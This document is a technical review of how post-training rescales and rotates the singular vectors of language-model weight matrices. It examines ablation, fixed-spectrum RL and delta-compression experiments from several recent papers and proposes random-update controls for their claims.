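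He and Cao treat the larger scaling of the output matrix as a general feature of reasoning models, and suggest that it encourages long answers by making the model less likely to stop. However, their reasoning models in the table all come from the series that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model. The other heavily trained reasoning models in Qi and colleagues' set don't seem to show this larger scaling. If every output matrix had shifted by 35%, the shifts in each model would have a standard deviation of more than 10 points. The actual standard deviations are 0.8 points for MiMo, 3.0 for OLMo 3 Think and 2.5 for Klear-Reasoner. The growth of the output matrix seems to come from DeepSeek's training recipe more than from learning to reason.

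### Do equal rotations reveal anything about post-training?

He and Cao's second regularity is that post-training rotates the left and right singular vectors in nearly the same way. They computed Q₁ = U₀ᵀU₁ and Q₂ = V₀ᵀV₁, whose entries are the cosine similarities between the old and new singular vectors on each side, and found that the two matrices were nearly identical. They measured the mismatch by how far Q₁ᵀQ₂ was from the identity matrix, which the product would equal if both sides had rotated in exactly the same way. The mismatch was consistently much lower between a base model and its post-trained versions than between two base models. The vectors had still rotated a long way, so the agreement wasn't simply due to a lack of training.

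From the two regularities they built a compact description of post-training:

W₁ ≈ (U₀Q)(αΣ₀)(V₀Q)ᵀ

Here α is the common scaling factor and Q is the shared rotation. They found the same pattern in models trained with RL and at every point during training, and describe it as a fundamental law of how weights change in post-training.

The first-order rules predict this pattern for almost any small update, including a random one. In a random update, P_ij and P_ji are independent, so their sum and difference are typically the same size. The rotation shared by the left and right singular vectors is then larger than the difference between their rotations by a factor of (σᵢ + σⱼ)/|σᵢ − σⱼ|, which is 199 for singular values of 1.00 and 0.99.

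The same rules give a rough estimate of the mismatch. If the singular values are similar and a random update has relative size r, the mismatch should be about r/2 times the mismatch between two unrelated rotations, or about a tenth of it for an update of 19%. Uneven singular values would raise the figure somewhat. A random update should therefore produce large rotations with a low mismatch.

A comparison between two base models can't rule this out. The weight difference between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has a larger norm than the original weights, so the rules for small updates don't apply. The higher mismatch may just reflect this much larger difference.

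This finding needs a control that applies a random update of the same size as the real one. He and Cao instead compare their models with another base model. Altaf's random updates to Qwen3-0.6B would be suitable, but Altaf used them to measure rank and accuracy, not rotations. Without such a control, the equal rotations aren't good evidence of a law specific to post-training.

A sharper test is to measure the share of P's off-diagonal energy that lies in its symmetric part. If the left and right rotations were exactly equal, the formula for their difference would require P_ij = P_ji, so P would be symmetric. For a random P, the share is half. A share well above half in a real update would show that training coordinates the two rotations more than expected by chance.

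The compact description also leaves out much of what training does. If Q mixes only channels with nearly equal singular values, then QΣ₀Qᵀ is nearly the same as Σ₀, and the formula reduces to W₁ ≈ αW₀, which only rescales the original weights. Anything else the model learned must therefore lie in the mixing of channels with unequal singular values and in the small departures from the formula. The formula also omits the out-of-frame part of the update, which holds about half of the update's energy in the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

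### Where the singular vectors turn most

In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) clearly show the link between close singular values and large rotations. They continued pretraining OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on mathematics, instructions, code or general text, mostly for 10 or 20 billion tokens. This isn't chat training, although one dataset combines instruction data with Stack Exchange questions and answers.

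They decomposed the attention matrices one head at a time. (A head is one of the parallel units of attention, with its own slice of the query, key, value and output matrices.) For each left singular vector, they took its highest absolute cosine similarity with any left singular vector of the other model, which they call the agreement.

The singular values barely changed, as in chat models. The singular vectors agreed least near narrow peaks in the spectrum, where many singular values lie close together. Borodin and colleagues conclude that these changes in the vectors drive the model's adaptation to a new domain. The first-order rules suggest a simpler explanation, that vectors near a peak turn the most because their singular values are close together, whatever the model is learning. Comparison with a random update of equal size would help to distinguish these explanations.

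They also found that some heads rotate a lot in every domain, while others do so in only one. This contrast is much stronger in a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens than in one pretrained on 20 billion. Crowding may explain part of this, because the narrow peaks also appear only with longer pretraining. It can't directly explain why the same head rotates further on mathematics than on general text, since the starting spectrum is the same for both. Part of that difference probably comes from the size of the update, which was smallest for general text. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the size of each head's update also indicated which heads mattered for the new domain better than agreement did.

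Agreement is an unreliable measure of how much a matrix has changed because it also depends on the spacing of the singular values. Two heads with updates of equal size can have very different agreement if the singular values of one are closer together. The norm of the update doesn't depend on this spacing.

### Energy shares and chance

The three parts of the update offer a measurement that doesn't depend on how individual vectors turn. The shares also have simple expected values for a random update. An m × n update has mn entries, and if they are random, its energy is spread evenly over any set of mn perpendicular directions. If k is the smaller of m and n, then P has k² entries, of which k are on the diagonal. The expected shares are

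- diagonal: k/(mn) = 1/max(m, n)
- off-diagonal: (k − 1)/max(m, n)
- out-of-frame: 1 − k/max(m, n)

In OLMo 2 7B, the four attention matrices are 4,096 × 4,096 and have no out-of-frame part. The three feed-forward matrices have dimensions of 4,096 and 11,008, so their out-of-frame share expected by chance is 1 − 4,096/11,008, or 0.63. The expected average over all seven matrices is 3 × 0.63/7, or 0.27. Qi and colleagues measured 0.26–0.27 for all three stages of this model's post-training. The table repeats the calculation for other models in their set.

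| Model | Out-of-frame share expected by chance | After SFT | DPO or RL stages that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.265 | 0.264–0.268 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.50 | 0.397 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.501 | 0.513 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 0.548 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.59 | 0.508 | 0.549–0.562 |

The shapes of the matrices explain most of the variation between models, as Qi and colleagues also recognise, so a share of one half doesn't mean that training favoured new directions. If anything, the real updates stay slightly closer to the pretrained frame than random ones would. This is clearest in the two heavily distilled models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where the diagonal part also contains some of the energy.

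The diagonal share expected by chance is about 0.0002 in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 0.0004 in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Of the 17 DPO and RL updates that Qi and colleagues count, 14 have a diagonal share of 0.001 or less. Qi and colleagues round to three decimal places, so these shares are hard to distinguish from chance. Two SFT updates have much larger shares, 0.149 in Klear-Reasoner and 0.204 in the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which are roughly 850 and 490 times the chance values.

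Several SFT updates fall between these extremes, with shares of 0.003 to 0.011. These shares are small but well above chance, and they can reflect a consistent change of scale. If training multiplies a matrix by 1 + c as part of an update of relative size r, the rescaling contributes a diagonal share of (c/r)². For MiMo, a share of 0.005 and an update of 18.9% correspond to a uniform rescaling of about 1.3%, close to the measured average shift of 1.6%. For Klear-Reasoner, the same calculation gives 11%, compared with a measured shift of 8.6%. The match is only approximate because the shares are averages over matrices, but it fits Qi and colleagues' observation that large diagonal parts are close to a uniform change of scale.

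Most of the energy goes into mixing and out-of-frame changes, as it would in a random update. The informative results are therefore the departures from chance, the largest of which is the rescaling in the two distilled models. Testing which part the new behaviour depends on requires removing or replacing the parts, because their energy doesn't determine this.

### Amplified channels and new directions

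Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, report a different pattern. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B on common-sense reasoning questions and plotted the singular values of matrices from randomly chosen layers. The spectra before and after training largely overlapped, except that the largest singular values had grown. The top singular vectors were nearly perpendicular to the pretrained vectors with the same index, while the lower ones had hardly moved.

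This result is the opposite of what the first-order rules predict for a small, evenly spread update. The strongest singular values are usually far apart, so their vectors should be the most stable. The result could still be real if the update was concentrated in a few channels about as strong as the top channels of the base matrix.

Si and colleagues matched the vectors by their position in the order, which may also exaggerate the change. If one strong channel grows and swaps places with another, both would look completely new, although neither has changed direction. The study covered one model and one narrow type of task, and its plots include no random update for comparison. The finding is weak evidence against the more uniform scaling that He and Cao found in released chat and reasoning models.

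Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) avoid the matching problem in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* by comparing each top singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix with every pretrained singular vector. They call a vector an intruder dimension if its highest cosine similarity is below a chosen threshold. They usually check the 10 left singular vectors with the largest singular values in each matrix and count the intruders across the whole model at a range of thresholds.

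An intruder dimension is a singular vector with a large singular value that doesn't resemble any single pretrained singular vector. It can still lie within the span of the pretrained vectors, so the pretrained matrix may already have been able to act on that direction. For example, a vector made of equal parts of 4,096 pretrained directions lies entirely within their span, but its cosine similarity with each of them is only 1/64.

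LoRA produced many intruder dimensions in Llama 2 7B models trained on code or mathematics at ranks up to 256, and in RoBERTa models at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. The strongest singular vectors of the fully fine-tuned weights kept a clear one-to-one match with the pretrained ones. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly perpendicular vectors that Si and colleagues found, though the models and tasks differed.

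Low rank is a plausible cause of the intruders. If two updates have the same norm, the one with fewer channels has stronger channels on average. In an update with 16 equal channels, each has a quarter of the update's norm, which is eight times the strength of the strongest channel in a random 4,096 × 4,096 update of the same norm. A channel that strong can enter the top of the spectrum as a new singular vector. When Shuttleworth and colleagues raised the LoRA rank to 2,048 for mathematics, the intruders disappeared and the result looked much like full fine-tuning, which supports this explanation.

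Scaling and learning rate also affect whether intruder dimensions appear. LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, where r is the rank and the developer sets α. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed α at 8 instead of setting it to 2r, even very high-rank updates had intruder dimensions. Higher learning rates also produced more of them. During training, the intruder dimensions gradually grew stronger and kept changing direction. Across training runs on one RoBERTa task, their number was closely correlated with how much the model forgot of its original language modelling (rank correlation 0.97), but not with its accuracy on the new task.

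Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, object to using the cosine similarity of singular vectors as evidence of forgetting. Reordering a network's hidden units can change the singular vectors without changing what the network computes, so low similarity does not necessarily mean that the model has forgotten something. This is less of a problem for fine-tuning, which starts from the base model's weights and is unlikely to reorder its units.

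They propose comparing subspaces instead. They keep enough of the strongest pretrained output directions to capture a chosen share of the matrix's energy, and count a new direction as an intruder only if it lies almost entirely outside the subspace they span. This is useful because a combination of strong pretrained directions no longer counts as new. It doesn't fully solve the reordering problem, since reordering a matrix's outputs generally moves this subspace too.

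According to the best available evidence, full fine-tuning barely changes the directions of the pretrained singular vectors with the largest singular values. A low-rank LoRA update may add new singular vectors to this top group, so anyone comparing singular vectors across released models needs to know which method the developers used.

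## Does the new behaviour depend on the rescaling or on the rotation?

Models keep most of their gains from post-training when researchers remove the rescaling of the pretrained channels, and rescaling alone produces almost none of those gains. The new behaviour therefore seems to depend mainly on the off-diagonal and out-of-frame parts of the update. The rescaling was tiny in most models, however, which weakens this evidence. In the two distilled reasoning models where it was large, removing it lowered mathematics test scores by 4 points in one and 20 in the other.

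### Adding back one part at a time

Qi and colleagues split each update into its diagonal, off-diagonal and out-of-frame parts, added selected parts to the weights the model had before that stage of training, and tested the result. They did this for all seven matrices in every layer at once. Each score is the unweighted average of five mathematics benchmarks (MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023, Minerva-Math and OlympiadBench).

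Of the 28 updates tested, 25 had raised the average score by at least one point. Without the diagonal part of the update, 24 of those 25 models stayed within 4.3 points of the full model. The table shows six of the 28 updates.

| Update | Before | Full update | Without diagonal | Diagonal only | Off-diagonal only | Out-of-frame only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo 7B, SFT | 9.6 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 44.7 |
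| OLMo 3 7B Think, SFT | 7.3 | 61.1 | 62.0 | 2.8 | 40.9 | 19.3 |
| Klear-Reasoner (Qwen3 8B), SFT | 21.2 | 60.4 | 56.1 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, SFT | 31.3 | 49.2 | 28.9 | 6.4 | 31.3 | 18.5 |
| MiMo 7B, RL from base | 9.6 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 10.5 | 36.8 | 39.9 |
| Klear-Reasoner, RL after SFT | 60.4 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 58.6 | 69.8 | 69.0 |

In the two RL rows, either the off-diagonal part or the out-of-frame part alone gives at least two-thirds of the gain. Qi and colleagues take this to mean that RL stores much the same change in both parts. The SFT updates are less predictable. In Klear-Reasoner, either part alone leaves the model worse than the base model, while the two together recover 89% of the gain.

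Each of these parts holds roughly half of the update's energy, mostly because of the shapes of the matrices. It would be useful to know whether a random half of an RL update works just as well. If so, the result would be stronger evidence about how robust RL updates are than about the pretrained frame.

The headline count also needs care, because a loss of up to 4.3 points is small next to MiMo's gain of 56, but some updates gained far less. One RL update to Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised the score from 35.8 to 42.1, and removing its diagonal part lowered the score to 38.6. It counts among the 24 although it lost more than half of its gain. The 24 also include the two Qwen3-14B updates whose parent model is in doubt, and leaving them out makes the count 22 of 23.

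Differences of a few points between scores may not mean much, because at least one score fell much more than expected. DeepScaleR is an RL update to the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The update's norm is about 0.1% of the norm of the weights, and its diagonal part holds about 0.1% of its energy (squared norm). That part alone is therefore roughly 0.003% of the norm of the weights, far less than the rounding error in a bf16 file. Adding it should leave the starting model practically unchanged, yet the score fell from 49.2 to 41.0. The drop probably comes from the testing or from the way the team rebuilt the weights.

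### When the diagonal part is too small to test

In most of the RL updates, the diagonal part holds at most 0.1% of the energy. If the update is 0.2% of the size of the weights, removing this part changes the weights by about 0.006%. Almost any change that small would leave accuracy intact, whichever directions it affected.

To separate the effect of the removed part's size from that of its direction, Qi and colleagues also removed a random component with the same Frobenius norm as the diagonal part, averaging the results over three seeds. For most updates, neither removal had an effect larger than the noise of about 3%, so the comparison was uninformative. Only two updates had a diagonal part large enough for the test.

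| Update | Diagonal share of energy | Full update | Without diagonal | Without random component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner, SFT | 14.9% | 60.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20.4% | 49.2 | 28.9 | 44.2 |

In Klear-Reasoner, removing the diagonal part lowered the score by 4.3 points, and removing the random component lowered it by 15.2. In the distilled DeepSeek model, the losses were 20.3 and 5.0 points.

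The control is a little hard to interpret. A random direction in a matrix with millions of entries is nearly perpendicular to the update, so subtracting a large component along it adds noise to the weights and removes almost nothing the model learned. If the team did this, the Klear-Reasoner result shows that undoing a rescaling does less damage than adding noise of the same size, about 11% of the weights' norm. That isn't very surprising, since a nearly uniform rescaling changes how strongly a matrix acts but not its directions. A stricter control would remove a random 14.9% of the update's own energy.

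The DeepSeek result is harder to dismiss. Removing the diagonal part lowered the model's score below that of its base model, four times the drop from removing the random component. The model often kept changing its approach without giving a final answer, and it wrote "Wait" an average of 171.7 times per response, up from 46.4.

Qi and colleagues treat this model as an outlier because it was heavily distilled, and point out that two later RL updates to it don't need their diagonal parts. But those updates start from the distilled weights, which already include the rescaling, so the results don't show that the model could do without the rescaling.

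### Replacing the singular values

He and Cao tested the rescaling differently. They kept a post-trained model's singular vectors and replaced its singular values with those of the base model, multiplied by a rounded scaling factor α′:

W₁ → U₁(α′Σ₀)V₁ᵀ

For the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, α′ was 0.9 for every matrix. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85.1% to 85.6%, but accuracy on the harder MATH-500 fell from 65.5% to 61.7%. In the instruct versions of three larger models, GSM8K accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point.

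Training had already multiplied the singular values in that model by about 0.9, so this edit typically changes them by less than 1% and keeps the rescaling. In the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, α′ was 1, so the edit does restore the base values, but training had barely changed them. The experiment confirms that one factor per matrix type describes the singular values well, but it doesn't show that a large rescaling is unnecessary.

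As a control, He and Cao inserted the singular values of the general Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, again multiplied by α′, and accuracy fell to 0% on all four of their benchmarks. They attribute this to the values' different distribution. However, the borrowed values are also about a third smaller on average, so the control both weakened every matrix and changed the shape of its spectrum. Scaling the borrowed values up to the original energy would separate the two effects.

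The distilled reasoning models often improved after the replacement. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K accuracy rose from 62.9% to 69.5% and MATH-500 accuracy from 32.7% to 41.5%. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, which is very short for a reasoning model, may be part of the reason. After the replacement, the average GSM8K answer shrank from 540 to 427 tokens, so the limit probably cut off fewer answers. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because the distilled Llama model also improved, from 60.2% to 68.7%, while its answers grew slightly longer.

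This is the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that collapsed when Qi and colleagues removed its diagonal part. He and Cao set α′ to 1.0 for six of the matrix types but to 1.4 for the output matrix, close to its trained value of 1.36, whereas Qi and colleagues removed the rescaling from every matrix, including the output matrix. The growth of the output matrices may therefore be the part of the rescaling that this model needs. Without it, attention adds about a quarter less to the hidden state than the rest of the network was trained to receive.

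The comparison isn't exact, because removing the diagonal part of an update differs slightly from restoring the singular values, and the teams used different tests and answer lengths. An easy check would be to remove the diagonal part from the output matrices alone.

### Does rescaling act like a temperature?

The temperature to which He and Cao compare the rescaling is a setting that makes a probability distribution flatter or sharper. Attention compares a query q with each key k, computes the score q·k/√d, where d is the length of these vectors, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. Multiplying every singular value of a matrix by α multiplies the whole matrix by α. If this happens to both the query and key matrices, each score becomes

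(αq)·(αk)/√d = α² (q·k/√d)

This is equivalent to dividing the scores by a temperature of 1/α², which is 1.23 when α = 0.9. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their attention weights change from 88% and 12% to about 83% and 17%. The order of the scores doesn't change.

The algebra is right for a model without bias terms in its queries and keys, but it covers only the query and key matrices. Scaling the value and output matrices changes how much attention adds to the hidden state, and scaling the feed-forward matrices changes how much the feed-forward network adds, so neither acts as a temperature in this sense. Some architectures also cancel the effect. For example, Qwen3 models normalise each query and key before comparing them, so multiplying the query and key matrices by a constant doesn't change the attention weights. This may be one reason why Klear-Reasoner, which is built on Qwen3,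 performed well without its diagonal part.

He and Cao also measured attention entropy, which is high when a model spreads its attention evenly over many tokens. They restored the base singular values without a scaling factor and ran the models on questions from several datasets. The entropy barely changed in the Qwen models, which they take as a sign that post-training doesn't change the structure of attention. The result also suggests that the temperature effect is weak in practice, since removing a factor of 0.9 should otherwise have made attention visibly sharper.

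Their explanation of long reasoning, that the enlarged output matrices make a model less likely to stop, fits the evidence less well. If it were right, undoing the enlargement should shorten the reasoning, but when Qi and colleagues undid it along with the rest of the rescaling, the model got stuck in longer loops.

### Undoing the rotation on one side

He and Cao restored the base model's singular vectors on one side of each attention matrix and kept the post-trained vectors on the other. The models produced nonsense and scored 0% on every benchmark. The same happened with the feed-forward matrices, whichever side they changed. They then applied the rotation measured on the untouched side to the restored base vectors, which recovered most of the accuracy. In the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, correcting the attention matrices this way brought GSM8K accuracy back to about 84%, compared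 with 85.1% originally.

The collapse doesn't establish their conclusion that the rotation encodes the core of what post-training teaches, because it would also happen in a model that had learned nothing. As explained in the previous section, a tiny update can turn singular vectors with nearly equal singular values a long way on both sides while hardly changing the matrix, because the two rotations cancel. Undoing the rotation on only one side removes the cancellation. For a 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity whose singular vectors had turned by 45°, undoing one rotation would change the matrix by 77% of its norm. The mismatch can therefore wreck a language model's matrices after almost any update.

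The signs of singular vectors can cause the same damage. Reversing both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves a channel unchanged, so a program may return either version. If it returns one version for the base matrix and the other for the post-trained matrix, mixing the two sets reverses that channel's output. He and Cao allow for this when they compare vectors, but their formula for the one-sided test doesn't match the signs. Their repair corrects the signs automatically, because the measured rotation includes them.

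The test shows that the rotations on the two sides must match. The repair works because post-training rotates both sides by nearly the same amount, as the previous section's first-order rules predict even for a random update. It works less well in some feed-forward matrices. In the distilled Llama model, GSM8K accuracy returned to only about 39–40%, compared with 60.2% originally, so the small differences between the two rotations seem to matter there. Repairing a rectangular matrix on its longer side also confines it to the pretrained frame, which discards some of the part outside that frame.

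To test what the rotation contributes, one has to undo it for the left and right singular vectors together, which leaves the base model's vectors with the post-trained singular values. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *The Path Not Taken*, made this swap in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model after more than 3,000 steps of RL. The resulting model fell far short of the full RL model's gains. The opposite swap, which combined the RL model's vectors with the singular values from before RL, kept most of the gains.

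Changes in the singular values made up only about 3% of the norm of this RL update, or 0.1% of its energy, which is close to what a random update would give. Restoring the old values therefore undoes very little of the update, while restoring the old vectors undoes nearly all of it. The gains follow the vectors in this experiment, but they would probably do so for any update that didn't particularly favour rescaling.

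### Training with fixed singular values

Preventing a change during training is a better test of whether a model needs it, because the model can then learn the task another way. Zhu and colleagues write each matrix as W = UΣ₀Vᵀ and freeze Σ₀. At each step, AdamW updates U and V separately. They then replace each with the nearest matrix with orthonormal columns, so the singular values of W never change.

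Two base models were trained with RL on mathematics problems for 400 steps. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem. The AdamW and Muon rows use the best of several learning rates.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4 | 15.6 |
| AdamW | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| Muon | 29.0 | 45.5 |
| AdamW with fixed singular values | 29.4 | 47.0 |

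The larger model matched AdamW's final score after 260 steps, so RL can evidently teach these models mathematics without changing any singular values in the constrained matrices. This is the strongest evidence that RL doesn't need rescaling, because the result doesn't depend on how much rescaling ordinary training produces.

The improvement in the table probably comes from taking steps in U and V, which changes the relative sizes of the steps, rather than from keeping the spectrum fixed. Zhu and colleagues also tested Pion, another optimiser that preserves singular values, and it did worse than the best AdamW runs on both models. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that rescaling does harm.

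In a further run on the smaller model, they trained Σ along with the vectors. The score was 29.6, compared with 29.4 when Σ was frozen, and the singular values changed by only 0.0065%. The learning rate may explain why they changed so little, so the run may not show that rescaling is unnecessary. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, whatever the parameter's size. At the rate they used for the vectors, 0.000001, a parameter can move by about 0.0004 in 400 steps. That is noticeable for an entry of a singular vector, which is typically about 0.02 in a model of this size, but negligible for a singular value near 1. If Σ had the same learning rate, it could hardly have moved.

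Training only the singular values brought limited improvement. However, this control has limited capacity to learn by design, since it trains only 2,048 values for a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, which has more than four million entries.

The base singular values are also good enough for skills other than mathematics. Zhu and colleagues took three RL versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, specialised in coding, tool use and long-context memory, and merged the changes in their singular vectors while keeping the original model's singular values. The merged model reached 106% of the coding specialist's score on coding, and over 99% of the other two specialists' scores on tool use and long-context memory.

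These results all concern RL, which rescales the singular values very little. Nobody seems to have repeated the fixed-spectrum experiment with the kind of distillation that produced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. If a model distilled that way did just as well with its singular values frozen during training, the original model's apparent dependence on rescaling would only reflect how it happened to learn.

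### Limiting rotation during fine-tuning

Rotation may carry the new behaviour and also damage old abilities. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a way to limit the damage by adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ‖UₖᵀΔWVₖ‖_F²

Uₖ and Vₖ contain the top k singular vectors of the starting matrix, with k = 768, and λ = 1 sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is based on the energy in the top-left 768 × 768 block of P, the update written in the pretrained frame. Despite the method's name, it discourages rescaling as well as rotation, though only 768 of the block's roughly 590,000 entries are on the diagonal, which represents rescaling.

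The method protects the strongest channels because they seem to affect the loss most. In the first attention layer, a block with about 5% of the entries of P received about 20% of the squared gradient. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the protected block has 3.5% of the entries, so most of the mixing can still change, including mixing between strong and weak channels.

The experiments fine-tuned three instruct models on mathematics. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on six others, which cover science, general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and safety.

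| Model | Maths: before | SFT | SFT with penalty | Other: before | SFT | SFT with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

The penalty didn't hinder the models in learning mathematics, so that learning doesn't seem to require large changes among the strongest channels. The penalty also roughly halved the loss of other abilities in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it removed only about a quarter of the loss in the smaller one, so most of the forgetting in that model must have another source. The benefit lasted through a later stage of RL, and the models trained with the penalty were still 1.1 to 1.4 points ahead on the other benchmarks afterwards.

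These results fit the idea that mixing among the strongest channels does some harm, but they don't establish it, because any penalty on the update also keeps the model closer to its starting point. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* partly addresses this by varying k. Protecting every channel, which amounts to penalising the whole update, held back learning in mathematics, while a range of intermediate values of k worked well. Penalising an equally large block of weaker channels, with λ adjusted to keep the update the same size, would show whether it matters that the protected channels are the strongest.

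## How many singular directions are needed to keep the new behaviour?

After reinforcement learning on mathematics, one singular direction per matrix can restore most of the gain if its strength is multiplied several times. Models fine-tuned for general chat, code or mathematics usually need hundreds per matrix, though a few dozen can be enough for narrow tasks. How an update's energy is spread across its singular directions doesn't predict these numbers well.

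### Truncating an update

The basic experiment keeps the k strongest channels of each update, drops the rest and adds the result to the base weights:

W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ

Adding k singular directions of the weight difference to the base weights gives the base model when k = 0 and the post-trained model when all directions are included. Testing several values of k shows how many directions are needed for the new behaviour to appear.

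By the Eckart–Young theorem, which Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936, no other choice of k channels comes closer to the update in energy. For any matrix B of rank k or less,

‖ΔW − B‖_F² ≥ σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …

and the truncated update reaches this limit exactly.

A model's behaviour depends on what the update does to real inputs, which the theorem does not take into account. Suppose an update has two channels with strengths 3 and 1, so the first holds 90% of the update's energy. If hidden states typically have a component of 0.1 along the first input direction and 1 along the second, the first channel produces an output of size 0.3 and the second an output of size 1. The second channel then accounts for about 92% of the output's energy, but truncating the update to one channel discards it.

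The choice of channels can account for the inputs. If C is the average of xxᵀ over real inputs x, the best k channels for preserving the matrix's output come from truncating ΔWC^(1/2) to rank k and then multiplying on the right by C^(−1/2). This preserves the output of only one matrix, and later layers may amplify a small error or suppress a large one.

### Signs without sizes

Engineers trying to compress updates have run most of the truncation experiments. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares truncation with a much cruder method. This method replaces every entry of each update matrix with its sign, +1 or −1, and multiplies the matrix by the average absolute size of its original entries. It then briefly tunes these scale factors so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the original. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. MT-Bench scores are out of 10,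 and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

| Version | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.6 | 39.0 | – |
| Full chat update | 22.7 | 45.3 | 6.56 |
| Top 16 channels | 7.1 | 42.6 | 4.73 |
| Top 128 channels | 17.8 | 43.9 | 5.68 |
| Signs and one scale | 18.3 | 41.1 | 6.31 |
| Signs and one tuned scale | 20.2 | 45.0 | 6.47 |

With 16 channels, the model did worse at mathematics than the base model. With 128, it recovered less than half of the GSM8K gain and was still clearly worse at conversation. Tuning the truncated versions raised their MT-Bench scores slightly but lowered their GSM8K scores further.

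For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the signs take up as much memory as 128 channels at 16 bits per number. Because they cover every entry, the signs keep a rough version of all 4,096 channels. If the entries of the update follow a Gaussian distribution, the scaled signs approximate it with an error of 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, of its energy. The top 128 channels would have to hold about 64% of the energy to do as well, which is unlikely for a chat update with a long tail of singular values. This is consistent with the Eckart–Young theorem, which compares matrices of equal rank rather than equal file size.

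The weak channels of this chat update therefore matter as a group, but the model can work with approximate versions of them. Liu and colleagues found similar results in other models of the time, mostly chat models, with up to 70 billion parameters.

### More channels or more precision

Ping, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-CoMe*, combined the two methods by storing the singular vectors themselves at low precision. For an m × n matrix, k channels at b bits per number take up bk(m + n) bits. Fixing the total at one bit per weight, as in BitDelta, gives

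k = mn / (b(m + n))

so halving the precision doubles the number of channels. They tried several settings on WizardMath 7B, a mathematics model built on Llama 2 7B. The base model scores 11.0 on GSM8K and the uncompressed mathematics model 55.2. The channel counts below follow from the formula for the model's 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrices.

| Bits per number | Channels kept | GSM8K | Share of gain kept |
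|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 43.3 | 73% |
| 8 | 256 | 47.8 | 83% |
| 4 | 512 | 51.6 | 92% |
| 3 | 683 | 51.8 | 92% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 50.6 | 90% |
| 8, then 3, then 2 | 1,002 | 53.6 | 96% |

In the last row, the top two channels get 8 bits, the next 32 get 3 bits and the rest get 2 bits. Strong channels need more precision because a channel's strength multiplies any rounding error in its vectors. Each extra bit roughly halves the rounding error, so a channel ten times as strong needs about three more bits for the same error in the output.

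For this model, about an eighth of the channels are enough for nine-tenths of the gain, and a quarter are enough for nearly all of it. The number needed could be slightly lower, since the rows with more channels also have more rounding error. Ping and colleagues chose the best setting by its GSM8K score, so that score may slightly overstate its performance, but the same setting also did well on other benchmarks. Over eight benchmarks covering mathematics, code, chat and images, low-rank truncation averaged 47.8, BitDelta 49.3 and the mixed method 53.2, compared with 53.5 for the uncompressed models.

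Truncation did particularly badly on OpenChat 3.5, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. Chat training had raised its GSM8K score from 52.2 to 77.1. The truncated version scored 50.5, losing the whole gain, while the mixed version scored 74.8.

### Larger updates are harder to compress

These are old models. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on newer ones in *Principled SVD-based Delta Compression via Quantization Error Minimization* and proposed PrinMix, a successor to Delta-CoMe. PrinMix uses sample inputs to estimate the output error that each channel would cause at each precision, then solves an optimisation problem to divide the available bits among the channels. Many weak channels get no bits. All the compressed updates below are a sixteenth of their original size.

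| Model and test | Base | Full update | Low rank | BitDelta | Delta-CoMe | PrinMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, HumanEval | 72.0 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 84.8 | 94.8 | 70.3 | 84.0 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 70.6 | 86.0 | 72.2 | 1.4 | 82.4 | 82.7 |
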